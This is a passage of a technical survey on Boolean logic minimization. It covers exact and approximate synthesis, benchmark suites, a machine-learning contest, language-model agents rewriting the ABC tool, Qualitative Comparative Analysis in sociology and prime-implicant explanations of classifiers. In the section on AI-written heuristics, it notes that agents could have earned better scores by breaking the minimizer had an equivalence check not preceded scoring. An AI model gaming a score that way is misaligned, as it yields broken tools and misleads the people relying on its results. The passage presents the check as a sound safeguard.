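The first row was completed only in 2026. In March, *A Simple Constructive Bound on Circuit Size Change Under Truth Table Perturbation* (Krinkin, 2026) reported exact sizes for 220 of the 222 classes. For the other two, the solver had found ten-gate circuits but ran out of time before determining whether nine gates would suffice. By September, *Leveraged Learning* (2026) was using a dataset in which ten gates was proven optimal for both. The gaps in the second row come from *Cirbo* (2024) and *Simplifier* (2025), which describe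 databases of small circuits. Donald Knuth found the exact sizes for all 616,126 classes of five-input functions. For six inputs, he proved that the minimum is 12 gates for testing whether the number of 1s is divisible by three, but he could not determine the minimum for testing whether the remainder is one or two.

Krinkin's sizes also show how many gates a single don't-care can save. Changing one row of an n-input truth table changes the minimum AIG size by at most n gates, and some four-input functions reach that limit. A function that is true only on 0111 and 1000 needs seven gates, but three are enough if one of those outputs may be 0. The average difference between neighboring classes was about one gate.

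Minimizers now use exact synthesis on small pieces of larger circuits. In *On-the-fly and DAG-aware*, Riener, Haaswijk and colleagues compute optimal replacements as needed, taking don't-cares into account, instead of looking them up in a stored table. Because replacements can overlap, their program first collects many candidates and then chooses a compatible set with a heuristic, so the choice is not guaranteed to be optimal even when each replacement is.

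### Circuits that are allowed to be wrong

All the methods so far produce circuits with correct outputs, even when they cannot find the smallest circuit. Approximate logic synthesis allows wrong outputs, within a limit the designer sets, to make the circuit smaller, faster or more economical. Suppose a circuit computes a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255. Fixing the last bit at 0 removes the logic for that bit and changes the brightness by at most 1, which viewers are unlikely to notice.

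The designer has to choose what to limit, such as how often errors occur or how large they can be. A limit on frequency allows errors of any size, and the flawed Pentium made errors so rarely that it would have met almost any such limit. A limit on the maximum error applies to every input, and it requires a proof, much like an equivalence check, that no input makes the two results differ by more than the limit.

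*Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* (2025) presents a program that makes many local changes under such a limit. The program first uses simulation to eliminate changes that produce too large an error on some input. It then uses a SAT solver to help select among the rest, since passing a simulation does not prove that a change is safe. Compared with the best earlier method, the program ran about thirty times faster and produced circuits with 18.2% less area and 4.9% less delay. It handled circuits of up to 38,540 nodes, far fewer than the millions that ABC can minimize while preserving a circuit's exact function.

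This tradeoff suits image processing and some machine learning, where small numerical errors do little harm, but not circuits that compute memory addresses, because an address that is off by 1 points to the wrong data.

### How industry divides the work

For ordinary circuits, the industry separates the search for a small circuit from the proof that it is correct. A synthesis program may use any heuristic, and a separate checker compares the result with the golden model before engineers sign off on the design for manufacture. Biere (2024), in a talk on hardware equivalence checking, said that such checks had been widely used in industry for more than twenty years, and listed Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys among the suppliers. Engineers repeat the check after synthesis and after later changes to the design. According to the slides on industrial practice, it is feasible for a million gates or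 more.

With a reliable checker, a minimizer can try riskier simplifications. Brayton and Mishchenko suggest that a program could assume something that is probably true of a circuit but hard to prove, simplify the circuit accordingly, and check the result. If the check fails, the program can return to a safer method. The same protection makes it practical to let AI agents rewrite ABC's own code. But a checker can run out of time before it finds either a proof or a difference, even when the circuit is correct, so the minimizer can safely use only simplifications that the checker can verify.

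The minimizer and the checker are also not fully independent. Brayton and Mishchenko advise having the checker apply the same transformations as the minimizer, or stronger ones, to make the proof easier. But if both use the same faulty code, the checker could miss the minimizer's mistake. One safeguard is to have the solver write out its proof for a small separate program to verify. In Biere and colleagues' tests on optimized circuits, such a program confirmed 331 of Kissat's 335 proofs for the 2012 set within the time limit, and all 309 for the 2020 set. Another safeguard is to verify the checker itself. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) gives a machine-checked proof that its sweeping program merges only equivalent signals.

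## Benchmark suites, contests and AI-written heuristics, 1985 to 2026

An equivalence check proves that a minimized circuit is correct, but not that it is small. Since 1985, researchers have compared minimization programs by running them on shared collections of test circuits, called benchmark suites, and measuring the resulting circuits. The minimum size of almost all these test circuits is unknown, so a suite can rank programs but not show how far their results are from the minimum.

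### Circuits from industry

The oldest of these suites was meant for test generation, which means finding inputs that expose a defect in a manufactured chip. Hideo Fujiwara presented a fast algorithm for it in 1983, when research groups still tried their programs on their own circuits. In *History of Test Generation Algorithms and Benchmarks*, Fujiwara (2011) recalls meeting Franc Brglez of Bell Northern Research in 1984 and planning a joint session at the 1985 International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS) in Kyoto. Companies in the United States and Japan gave them ten real circuits, which participants received on magnetic tape. *The ISCAS '85 benchmark circuits and netlist format* (Bryan, 1988) lists 160 to 3,512 gates and 524 to 7,744 possible faults per circuit. A program scored well if it found a test for each fault or proved that none exists. In 1988 a program called SOCRATES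 did so for every fault in all ten circuits.

Developers of logic minimizers adopted the same circuits. Three of the five circuits in the earlier table of don't-care experiments (c1355, c2670 and c5315) come from the 1985 suite. Later suites were larger, and some were designed for minimization from the start. Many of their users measure circuit size in lookup tables (LUTs) instead of gates. A LUT is a small memory that can store any function of its four or six inputs. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, consist mainly of LUTs and the wiring between them.

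| Suite | Circuits | Suppliers | Usual score | How it aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCAS'85 | 10, without registers | US and Japanese companies | Faults tested; later also size and delay | One program handled every fault by 1988 |
| ISCAS'89 | 31, with registers | Contributors to a second ISCAS session | Faults tested | The functions of some circuits were unknown |
| MCNC (1991) | Both ISCAS suites and others | Earlier workshops and conferences | Literals, gates or LUTs; delay | Developers tuned their programs to it |
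| IWLS 2005 | 84, with registers | OpenCores, Faraday, other websites and older suites | Size and delay | Taking out the registers leaves far too many inputs and outputs |
| EPFL (2015) | 23, without registers | A university team, partly from OpenCores designs | Six-input LUTs and levels | Still in use in 2026 |

MCNC is the Microelectronics Center of North Carolina, which maintained and distributed the older suites, and IWLS is the International Workshop on Logic Synthesis.

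Companies that sell synthesis software usually demonstrate it on their customers' confidential designs, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. With donated circuits and the public source code of SIS or ABC, researchers could run a rival's program on the same circuits and the same computer, and check its output for errors. But donors often set conditions. Davidson writes in *Notes on ITC'99 Benchmarks* that several companies that contributed to another test-generation suite wanted to remain anonymous, and that the donors did not wish to support their designs.

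### Circuits whose history nobody recorded

The 1989 circuits came without schematic diagrams, and Brglez, Bryan and Kozminski promised a description of each circuit's function only "if known" in *Notes on the ISCAS'89 Benchmark Circuits* (1989). Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes at the University of Michigan later reverse-engineered several of the ISCAS circuits to find out what they did.

For the circuit alu4, this missing information hid a large error. Standard programs reduced it to around 1,000 gates, and researchers considered that normal. After a long effort, Schmidt and Fišer identified alu4 in *A Prudent Approach to Benchmark Collection* (2016) as the 74181, a Texas Instruments chip. A manual design from 1970 needs the equivalent of 85 two-input gates, so researchers had spent decades comparing circuits about twelve times larger than necessary.

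The function ex1010 has a similar history. Rudell labeled it random in 1986, but it then circulated for a quarter of a century without that label. Schmidt and Fišer also found that a 1993 conversion to an industrial file format had damaged part of the MCNC suite. Most circuits kept their size, but four, including alu4, grew by an order of magnitude. Anyone who compared a new program's results on the 1993 files with an old program's results on the 1991 files could have mistaken the damage for a difference between the programs.

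*The EPFL Combinational Benchmark Suite* (2015), by Amarú, Gaillardon and De Micheli, introduced 23 circuits from the Swiss university EPFL and documents what nearly all of them compute. Ten do arithmetic, ten are controllers and similar logic, and three are extremely large. The starting versions are deliberately inefficient. The circuit for the hypotenuse of a right triangle, for example, has 214,335 AND gates in 24,801 levels. Anyone can submit a better version made of six-input lookup tables (LUTs). The organizers check that each submission is equivalent to the original and publish the best results with the submitters' names, keeping separate records for the fewest LUTs and the fewest levels.

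Each record is a proven upper bound on the minimum, and papers on synthesis now often report how many records a new method has broken. The table does not measure how well a program works when a designer has little time, since a record may have taken weeks of computation. It also provides no lower bounds. The three largest circuits, with 16 to 23 million gates, came from randomly generated functions, and Amarú and colleagues warn that far smaller versions may exist.

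### Circuits with a known answer

Cong and Minkovich (2007), in *Optimality study of logic synthesis for LUT-based FPGAs*, argued that a 10% lead over a rival might be insignificant if both programs' circuits were more than three times the minimum size. They therefore built circuits whose minimum size was known. They started from a small block with five inputs and five outputs, for which an exact solver had proved that seven four-input LUTs were the fewest possible. Then they stacked copies of it in layers, so that every block in the top layer depends on every block in the bottom layer by exactly one route. A LUT that straddles two blocks therefore never reduces the total, and handling each block separately is optimal. Two layers of five blocks make G25, a circuit with 25 inputs that needs 70 LUTs. Adding layers gives circuits of any size.

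The proof assumes that a program only groups the existing gates into LUTs, a step called technology mapping. Cong and Minkovich named these circuits LEKO, for "Logic synthesis Examples with Known Optimal". They tested two academic programs, ABC and DAOmap, and the commercial programs of the FPGA makers Altera and Xilinx. Average results ranged from 3% above the optimum for Altera's program to 22% above it for DAOmap.

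The programs did far worse when they also had to redesign the logic. Cong and Minkovich tested this by rewriting G25 as an OR of product terms for each output and breaking the result into two-input gates. They called such circuits LEKU, for "Known Upper bounds", because a redesign might need fewer than 70 LUTs. The largest version had more than a million gates, and the four programs returned circuits between 72 and 504 times the known size.

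Fišer and Schmidt, in *The Observed Role of Structure in Logic Synthesis Examples* (2009), showed that the cause was the starting circuit. They ran ABC on three descriptions of the same function in two ways. ABC's usual script improves the gates it receives, whereas another of its commands builds a decision diagram, which does not depend on how those gates were arranged, and designs a new circuit from that. The table gives the number of LUTs:

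| Starting circuit | Usual script | Starting over from a decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| G25 as built | 72 | 102 |
| Rewritten, 814 gates | 189 | 102 |
| Rewritten, 1,167,054 gates | about 27,000 | 102 |

Discarding the structure improved the worst case but made the good starting circuit worse. For many large functions, the diagram would not fit in memory. Software licenses prohibited Fišer and Schmidt from publishing results for commercial programs.

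Cong and Minkovich conceded that they did not know how often anything similar to these artificial circuits occurs in practice, and that poor results on them need not mean poor results on real circuits. But they had reason to think these tests useful. An earlier study had built test cases with known answers for placement, the task of arranging a chip's components, and found that existing programs made wires up to 2.5 times longer than necessary. Within three years, new programs had cut the average excess to about 20%, and one of them also did 24% better on circuits from IBM.

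Schmidt and Fišer had become more skeptical by 2016. They rewrote 270 circuits, mostly from standard suites, in the same destructive way, and produced 7,414 starting descriptions of varying size. In 42% of cases, ABC shrank the circuit only by a roughly constant factor, so larger descriptions gave larger results. They reasoned that designers would have noticed such behavior in normal use, and concluded that these inputs lie outside the range for which the programs were intended. But alu4 is a real chip, and nobody noticed for decades that the results for it were too large, which weakens this argument. The LEKU figures are thus a poor estimate of the waste in a typical design, but they are evidence of a weakness that real designs can trigger.

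In *Multi-level Logic Benchmarks* (2017), Amarú, Soeken and colleagues built circuits with a nearly optimal number of levels. Each has two balanced trees of random two-input gates, which share the same 2^n inputs and feed one final gate. A circuit with n − 1 levels of two-input gates can depend on at most 2^(n−1) inputs, so at least n levels are necessary, and this design uses n + 1. They hid the structure by rewriting each circuit as a decision diagram, then gave the result to ABC and other programs. With 16 inputs, ABC returned 11 levels of AND gates, compared with 9 in the known circuit. With 1,024 inputs, it returned 1,267 levels instead of 19 and used 269,432 gates instead of 3,110. The objection to LEKU also applies here, because the programs again started from a misleading structure.

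### A contest with missing rows

The 2020 IWLS programming contest turned minimization into a learning problem. Contestants received only part of the truth table for each of 100 functions, and the organizers scored their circuits on other rows. Rai, Neto and colleagues describe the contest in *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (2020). The training, validation and hidden test sets for a function had 6,400 rows each, and a circuit could have at most 5,000 AND gates. According to *OPTDTALS* (2024), 50 of the functions came from arithmetic (such as the leading bits of a sum of two 256-bit numbers), 30 from irregular control logic and similar sources, and 20 from machine learning.

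An ordinary minimizer would treat the missing rows as don't-cares, which could be a serious mistake in this contest. With 000 and 111 missing, for example, it would again reduce the not-all-equal function to "always true" and get both hidden rows wrong. *OPTDTALS* used ABC to reproduce the training rows exactly, but the circuits were enormous and did poorly on unseen rows.

The winning team tried several methods on each function, including Espresso, networks of LUTs, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and kept the best result. The team also checked whether the rows matched a standard function such as an adder. If they did, the team could submit a circuit that was right on every row. This check only works when the organizers have chosen well-known functions.

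The winners' circuits were right on about 89% of the hidden rows and averaged roughly 2,500 gates. Another team used small decision trees and reached about 80% with roughly 140 gates. Rai and colleagues combined the best circuits from all the teams and found that 91% accuracy took about 1,140 gates on average, while lowering accuracy by two percentage points halved the size. These percentages are estimates from samples of rows, so they are much weaker evidence than an equivalence check.

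### Heuristics written by language models

ABC's users combine its commands into scripts, and the best order differs from circuit to circuit. Many researchers have used machine learning to find better scripts. *Rethinking Reinforcement Learning based Logic Synthesis* (2022) tested whether a script tuned on some circuits still works on others. It used ten private industrial circuits to find a sequence of ten commands and another thirty to evaluate it. The version tuned for speed cut the average delay to 47% of its original value on the ten training circuits, but only to 59% on the new ones.

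ABC's standard script also did worse on the new circuits, with 0.87 compared with 0.70, so the tuned sequence's worse result there is not necessarily a sign of overfitting. The tuned sequence's delay was about a third lower than the standard script's on both sets, so nearly all of its advantage carried over. However, it made the new circuits about 15% larger than the standard script did.

Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, used language models to rewrite ABC itself. First, an agent surveyed published research code, and the system added the most promising parts to ABC. Three coding agents then worked on separate parts of the program: the choice of command sequences, the minimization commands, and technology mapping. A planning agent decided what to change next. After each change, the system compiled ABC, ran it on circuits from several suites, including ISCAS and EPFL,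 and checked whether each resulting circuit was equivalent to the original. It computed a score, based on area and delay, only if every circuit passed. It kept improvements and undid changes that made the score worse.

A faulty minimizer can easily produce small circuits, so without the check before scoring, the agents could have received a better score for breaking one. The check applies only to the circuits. The rewritten program may still contain bugs that these suites do not trigger, so users would need to keep checking its output, as they already do with other synthesis software.

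In the table, lower scores are better:

| Version of ABC | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 |
| With existing research code added (the baseline) | 1.00 |
| Baseline with evolved command sequences | 0.962 |
| Baseline with evolved minimization | 0.957 |
| Baseline with evolved mapping | 0.988 |
| Baseline with all three | 0.917 |

Adding existing research code, including programs that Yu and Ren had helped to write, first improved the score by 17%. The agents' changes then improved it by 8.3%, so most of the total gain came from existing work. The language models cost about $2,400 in all, and each round took two to three hours on 87 computers.

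Yu and Ren found that the agents were good at adjusting thresholds that people had overlooked and at refining ABC's existing heuristics. Attempts at entirely new algorithms failed more often, because the code crashed, did not compile, or contained subtle errors the agents could not fix. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so later models may do better.

*SKILL* (Yang, 2026) uses language models to choose ABC's commands instead of rewriting them. It reports a 12.4% improvement in a combined measure of power, delay and area, compared with 7.3% for scripts written by experts and 10.1% for the best earlier learning method. The evidence is weaker than Yu and Ren's because the lead over the earlier method is about as large as the reported margin of error on each figure. The paper's breakdown of the EPFL suite also adds up to 26 circuits, but the suite has 23.

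Yu and Ren measured their final 8.3% improvement on the same suites that had guided the agents, and they report no results for circuits held out from the search. Some of the improvement may be specific to those suites. Testing the rewritten program on private designs, as the 2022 study did with thirty of them, would show how much. Newer public suites such as LogikBench, from the chip company Zero ASIC, could also help. LogikBench has more than 100 circuits with adjustable sizes, so a developer could tune a program on some sizes and test it on others.

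## Minimal formulas as explanations of social data, from 1987

The sociologist Charles Ragin brought logic minimization into social science with *The Comparative Method* (1987). Statistical methods usually estimate a cause's average influence across many cases. Ragin suspected that causes often work only in combination, and the data sets for comparing countries were too small to test complicated combinations statistically. An OR of product terms fits this view of causation because each term is a combination of conditions, and the OR allows different combinations to produce the same outcome. His Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) applies the Quine–McCluskey method to a table of cases, and many researchers have read the resulting formula as a set of causes. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) reports that a bibliography maintained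 by QCA researchers lists almost 2,500 publications on QCA and related methods.

### From cases to a formula

A researcher first chooses an outcome to explain, collects cases in which it could have occurred, and scores each case on a few conditions that might matter. Some scores require the researcher to choose thresholds. In Rubinson and Ragin's example, the condition "elderly" fully includes people over 79, excludes people under 60, and gives partial scores to those in between. The researcher then sorts the cases into the rows of a truth table. If cases in the same row have different outcomes, there may be a scoring error or a missing condition, so the researcher re-examines the cases. A row can still count as positive if most of its cases have the outcome.

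Software then minimizes the table. When it merges two rows, QCA researchers conclude that the condition that differed between the rows did not affect the outcome in that context.

Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, demonstrate the method on Olav Schram Stokke's data about ten attempts to shame countries that had violated international fishing agreements. Five attempts worked. Stokke considered five conditions:

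- a: the agreement's scientific advisers support the criticism.
- c: the country has violated an explicit conservation measure.
- s: the country expects to need new deals under the agreement.
- i: changing its behavior would be inconvenient for the country.
- r: ignoring the criticism would have political costs at home.

The ten cases fill only eight of the 32 possible rows:

| a | c | s | i | r | Did shaming work? |
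|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

Only the first two successful rows differ in exactly one condition, so they merge into asir. The result is "asir or acsi'r' or ac's'i'r'", which is barely shorter than a list of the successful rows.

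### Rows without cases

QCA researchers call the 24 empty rows logical remainders. If the software is allowed to treat them as don't-cares, the formula shrinks to "i' or sr", which means that shaming works if compliance is convenient, or if the country both needs future deals and faces political costs at home.

Unlike a circuit's don't-care, a remainder can occur and its outcome matters. A country could match one of the empty rows next year, and shaming it would either work or fail. The row has a correct answer that nobody knows, like the hidden rows in the 2020 IWLS contest. The short formula implies success in 16 of the 24 empty rows. Some of these 16 rows describe attempts without scientific support, although all the successful attempts had it.

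Ragin and Sonnett therefore propose a compromise that admits only "easy" counterfactuals, meaning assumptions that existing knowledge makes plausible. In the cases covered by the term asir, shaming worked even though compliance was inconvenient, so it would presumably also have worked had compliance been convenient, and they drop i. By the same reasoning, they drop r' from the other two terms, and c' and s' from the last one, because the opposite conditions should only have helped. But scientific support should also help, so dropping a would mean assuming that shaming would have worked without that support. They call this a "difficult" counterfactual, which needs its own argument. They keep a, and after they delete a redundant term the formula is "ai' or asr".

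| Solution | Formula | Empty rows where it implies success |
|---|---|---|
| Complex (no remainders) | asir or acsi'r' or ac's'i'r' | 0 |
| Intermediate (plausible remainders) | ai' or asr | 6 |
| Parsimonious (any remainders) | i' or sr | 16 |

Baumgartner objects in *Parsimony and Causality* that only the parsimonious formula can represent causes. QCA researchers commonly adopt the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account, in which a cause is an indispensable part of a combination that suffices for the effect. Suppose that wealth, strong left parties and a small foreign population together guarantee a high level of education. Adding a blond prime minister to those three conditions still guarantees it, but hair color isn't a cause because the other three are enough without it. Baumgartner applies the same test to whole terms. Suppose that A causes both C and E, that B is the only other cause of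 C, and that D is the only other cause of E. If C occurs without B, A must have caused it, so "C and not B" guarantees E. This term is a prime implicant but not a cause of E. Deleting redundant terms removes it and leaves "A or D".

By this standard, scientific support must be dropped from the fishing formula. Only two rows, 10010 and 00010, differ in scientific support (a) alone, and shaming failed in both. The table therefore gives no evidence that scientific support makes a difference. Ragin and Sonnett keep it because of what researchers already believed about shaming.

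One side worries that dropping a condition may lead a researcher to expect the outcome where it would not occur, and the other that keeping a condition may credit it with an influence that no case demonstrates. In an imaginary example from Ragin and Sonnett, six countries have strong left parties, strong unions and generous welfare states. Another thirteen have neither a strong left party nor a generous welfare state, and eight of those have strong unions. No country has a strong left party without strong unions, so nobody can tell from these cases whether the unions are necessary.

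Baumgartner also blames the algorithm. The Quine–McCluskey method removes a condition only by merging two rows, so when the second row is empty, the user has to assume an outcome for it, however implausible. His alternative, Coincidence Analysis, shortens a term whenever no observed case contradicts the shorter version, much as Espresso checks a shortened term against the inputs where the function is false. This produces the parsimonious formula without assuming outcomes for empty rows. But anyone who uses "i' or sr" as a rule for new disputes still makes the same 16 predictions.

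In 2025 Rubinson and Ragin left the choice to the researcher, but noted that it is standard practice to report the parsimonious solution and at least one other. In their example, they used interviews with 39 women whom the United States had returned to Mexico to study which of them intended to cross the border again. The parsimonious solution had seven terms and the intermediate solution had four. They preferred the intermediate solution, partly because two of the seven terms omitted strong ties to the United States. These ties were nearly a necessary condition, and they appeared in every term of the complex and intermediate solutions. Their presence in every term is a weak reason, since those solutions keep a condition unless there are grounds to remove it.

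Rubinson and Ragin also call the technique "descriptive" and hold that causal inference depends on studying the individual cases. *Common Errors in QCA* (2024), a guide for new users, likewise requires them to identify a mechanism before claiming causation. Calling the technique descriptive answers part of Baumgartner's objection, because a description may include conditions that make no difference. It also means accepting that the formula alone does not establish causes.

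### Random patterns and single errors

The Quine–McCluskey method returns a formula for any table in which the outcome sometimes occurs, even if the outcomes were assigned at random. The existence of a formula is therefore no evidence of a causal pattern, although its brevity might be. In Stokke's table, four of the eight rows are successes, and there are 70 ways to choose which four. For 17 of them, some formula with three literals or fewer fits perfectly, as "i' or sr" does for the real outcomes. So even if the five conditions had nothing to do with success, a formula this short would fit about one time in four.

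*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) adapted a permutation test to this problem. The test shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real one. QCA tries many combinations at once, which makes a chance result more likely, so Braumoeller also corrected for this. He then reexamined a study of why protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

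In 2014, Lucas and Szatrowski tested QCA on simulated data, where the researcher knows the true causes, and concluded that the method performed badly. Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, argued that QCA is justified for testing deterministic hypotheses with error-free measurements, conditions that few research areas meet.

Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem replied that these simulations had not tested QCA properly. Many had counted a formula as a failure if it contained only some of the true combinations of causes. When the data are too limited to identify the rest, such a formula is incomplete but not wrong.

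Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepted this point and scored false claims separately from missing ones. When several formulas fit the data, he counted only the best, which favors QCA. The method was still very sensitive to errors. In data sets of 300 cases with one incorrect case, about 38% of the causal claims were false, and with three incorrect cases more than 70% were. Adding correct cases did not help. These runs required every case in a truth-table row to agree, so one incorrect case could turn a positive row negative no matter how many correct cases the row contained. Requiring only 75% agreement improved the results considerably.

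Small studies offer fewer chances for data-entry mistakes, but they leave more rows empty. Half of the 199 QCA articles that Arel-Bundock surveyed had fewer than 63 cases. A single row can change the conclusion. If Stokke had recorded success instead of failure for row 11110 of the fishing table, the parsimonious formula would be "i' or s", and political costs at home would no longer appear to matter.

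Baumgartner and Falk continued the argument over how to score these tests in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models* (2024), where they consider Arel-Bundock's measure of correctness flawed. Defenders of QCA point out that researchers are supposed to know their cases well enough to catch errors, and Arel-Bundock agrees that this knowledge is crucial. Such knowledge offers less protection in a study with hundreds of cases.

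### When several formulas fit

The fishing data also fit a second formula, "i' or c's or cr". It is true on all four successful rows and false on all four failures, and removing any literal or term would make it wrong on at least one row. Like "i' or sr", it is therefore an irredundant cover and passes Baumgartner's test for a causal reading. The Quine–McCluskey method returns only "i' or sr", because it has two terms instead of three. A third term would need an extra row in a PLA, but in a study of fishing disputes the number of terms is at most a weak reason to prefer one explanation.

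The formulas differ on four of the empty rows and on whether it matters that a country broke an explicit commitment. A researcher might reject the second formula because the term c's makes the absence of a commitment part of a recipe for success, when a broken commitment ought to make shaming easier. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge about shaming that is not part of the minimizer's input.

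Baumgartner and Thiem (2017), in *Model Ambiguities in Configurational Comparative Research*, call this problem model ambiguity. They trace it mainly to researchers uncritically importing an algorithm unsuited to finding causes, which left them unaware of other formulas that fit their data. In one published study from rural sociology, the ambiguity was so extensive that no causal conclusion was possible. To gauge how common the problem is, they also examined 192 truth tables from 28 studies in applied sociology. They warn that practically every QCA study of the previous quarter century ran an unknown risk of presenting findings that its data did not support. *Navigating the Complexities of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* similarly casts doubt on the uniqueness of virtually all past results.

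Arel-Bundock's simulations give some idea of how often there is more than one formula, at least for one simple set of causes. He used software that reports alternative formulas. It found a single formula in 77% of runs, two in 13%, and 72 in one run. Baumgartner and Thiem want researchers to use software that can find the alternatives and to tell readers how many there are.

A circuit designer can build any minimum cover, but the choice of formula matters to a government deciding whether to secure an explicit commitment before it tries to shame a country over its fishing. The commitment is irrelevant under only one of the two formulas, and being shorter doesn't make a formula the right one to act on. The researcher has to report both, or find evidence outside the table that rules one out.

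## Prime implicants as reasons for a classifier's decision, 2018 to 2026

A truth table of social cases has empty rows, but a trained classifier returns a decision for every possible input. In principle, anyone with a copy of the classifier can work out which features settled a decision, without assuming anything about missing outcomes. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, observed that a classifier with yes-or-no features and two classes computes a Boolean function, even if it reaches its decisions by calculating probabilities. They defined an explanation of one decision as a set of feature values that meets three conditions:

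- The input has all of these values.
- The classifier makes the same decision on every input that has them.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees a "yes" decision is a prime implicant of the classifier's function. If the decision is "no", the set is a prime implicant of the negated function. Researchers also call such a set an abductive explanation or a minimal sufficient reason.

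Their example is a classifier that decides university admissions from four features: work experience (w), applying for the first time (f), passing the entrance exam (e) and a good grade average (g). It admits applicants whose estimated probability of admission is at least 50%, which are those for whom "wg or wfe or feg" is true.

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|
| w, f, e, g | admitted | wg; wfe; feg |
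| w', f, e, g | admitted | feg |
| w, f, e', g' | rejected | e'g' |
| w', f', e', g | rejected | w'f'; w'e' |

The third applicant failed the exam and has poor grades. Those two facts guarantee a rejection, so the work experience made no difference.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, points out that the formula for the whole classifier, "wg or wfe or feg", would be a trivial explanation of one decision, because it is the same for everyone admitted. A reason must therefore use the applicant's own values. A minimum cover can leave out valid reasons. For the not-all-equal function, the minimum cover {a'b, b'c, ac'} omits bc', one of the two reasons for the decision on input 110.

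To find the reasons, Shih and colleagues converted the classifier into a decision diagram and adapted Coudert and Madre's method for computing prime implicants, following only the branches that agree with the input. They tried this on a classifier that predicts the party of a member of Congress from 16 votes. Its diagram had 630 nodes. The decision for one Republican had 30 minimal reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes. But the conversion is NP-hard, and for some classifiers the diagram is too large to build.

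### Dropping features one at a time

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents a method that relies on a solver instead of the diagram. Marques-Silva had earlier worked on circuit design and co-written the SAT solver GRASP.

The program translates the classifier into constraints. In the neural networks tested, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Linear constraints can express this with one extra 0-or-1 variable per unit to record which case applies. The program then fixes every feature at its value in the input being explained and tests each feature in turn by freeing it. The solver looks for an input that agrees with the remaining fixed values but gets a different decision. If it finds one, the program fixes the feature again. If it proves that none exists, the feature stays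 free.

The program needs only one pass, with one solver call per feature, because freeing more features can only make a counterexample easier to find. The result is subset-minimal, meaning no feature can be dropped from it, but a smaller reason may exist. For the applicant with all four advantages, the program ends with feg if it tries w first and with wfe if it tries g first. It reaches the shortest reason, wg, only if it starts with f or e.

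Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest reason by collecting counterexamples. If the solver can change the decision by altering only features w, e and g, every reason must include at least one of the three. In each round, the program chooses a smallest set of features that includes a member of every such group found so far, and tests it. A counterexample adds another group, and the program stops when a set has none. Choosing each set is a covering problem, much like the last step of the Quine–McCluskey method, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

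They tested both methods on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, trained on twelve data sets with 9 to 32 features. For hepatitis patients, described by 19 features, subset-minimal reasons averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each. The smallest reasons averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds. On three of the data sets, the program could not find smallest reasons for all the cases within half an hour. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, a subset-minimal reason took about 53 seconds and kept 64% of the pixels on average, and the program found no smallest reason within an hour.

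Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four networks on the voting data. For the same Republican, they found reasons of three to five votes, and suggested that neural networks might generalize better than the earlier classifier. But the networks compute different functions from that classifier, so the shorter reasons are not evidence of a better method for finding reasons.

### Combinations that cannot occur

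Reasons can also be longer than necessary because they rule out impossible inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "took A and did not take B" describes the same patients as "took A". Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat impossible inputs as don't-cares, an idea they trace to McCluskey's work on circuits.

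In their example, a company's classifier shortlists graduates according to which courses they took. It shortlists a student who took probability and artificial intelligence (AI) but not logic or knowledge representation. The only minimal reason for this decision is "probability and AI but not logic". The university requires probability for the AI course, so the reason shrinks to "AI but not logic". If the university dropped this requirement, the shorter reason would be wrong, because the classifier rejects a student who took only AI.

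Adding don't-cares never makes the shortest reason longer, because every old reason still guarantees the decision and either remains minimal or contains a shorter one. Counting impossible inputs as "no" can make the shortest reason for a "yes" longer but never shorter. Gorji and Rubin compared the options on a classifier that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, the shortest reason had three literals with don't-cares and four when they ignored the constraints. When they counted impossible inputs as "no", the only reason included a literal for every variable.

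Constraints on which inputs are possible can increase the number of reasons. A classifier's decision about one tic-tac-toe position had eight minimal reasons. The number rose to 11 when Gorji and Rubin ruled out squares containing both an X and an O, and to 46 when they also required the players to have taken turns.

### Rare counterexamples and weaker guarantees

A single possible input, however unlikely, can make a feature a necessary part of a reason. When Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network recognized a 1, the reasons included pixels outside the digit, because ink there could have turned it into a 3. One response is to allow a few exceptions. The admissions classifier accepts an applicant who has everything except good grades, and the only minimal reason is wfe (work experience, first-time applicant and a pass in the exam). If all combinations of the remaining features are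 equally likely, any two of these three lead to admission 75% of the time. A user who accepts 75% gets a shorter reason, but it no longer guarantees admission. For example, an applicant with work experience and a pass in the exam is rejected if they have poor grades and have applied before.

Another response is to let the free features change only slightly, which is called a bounded neighborhood. A third is to replace them with fixed values, as in patching. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, determined how hard it is to find a smallest reason for a neural network under each definition:

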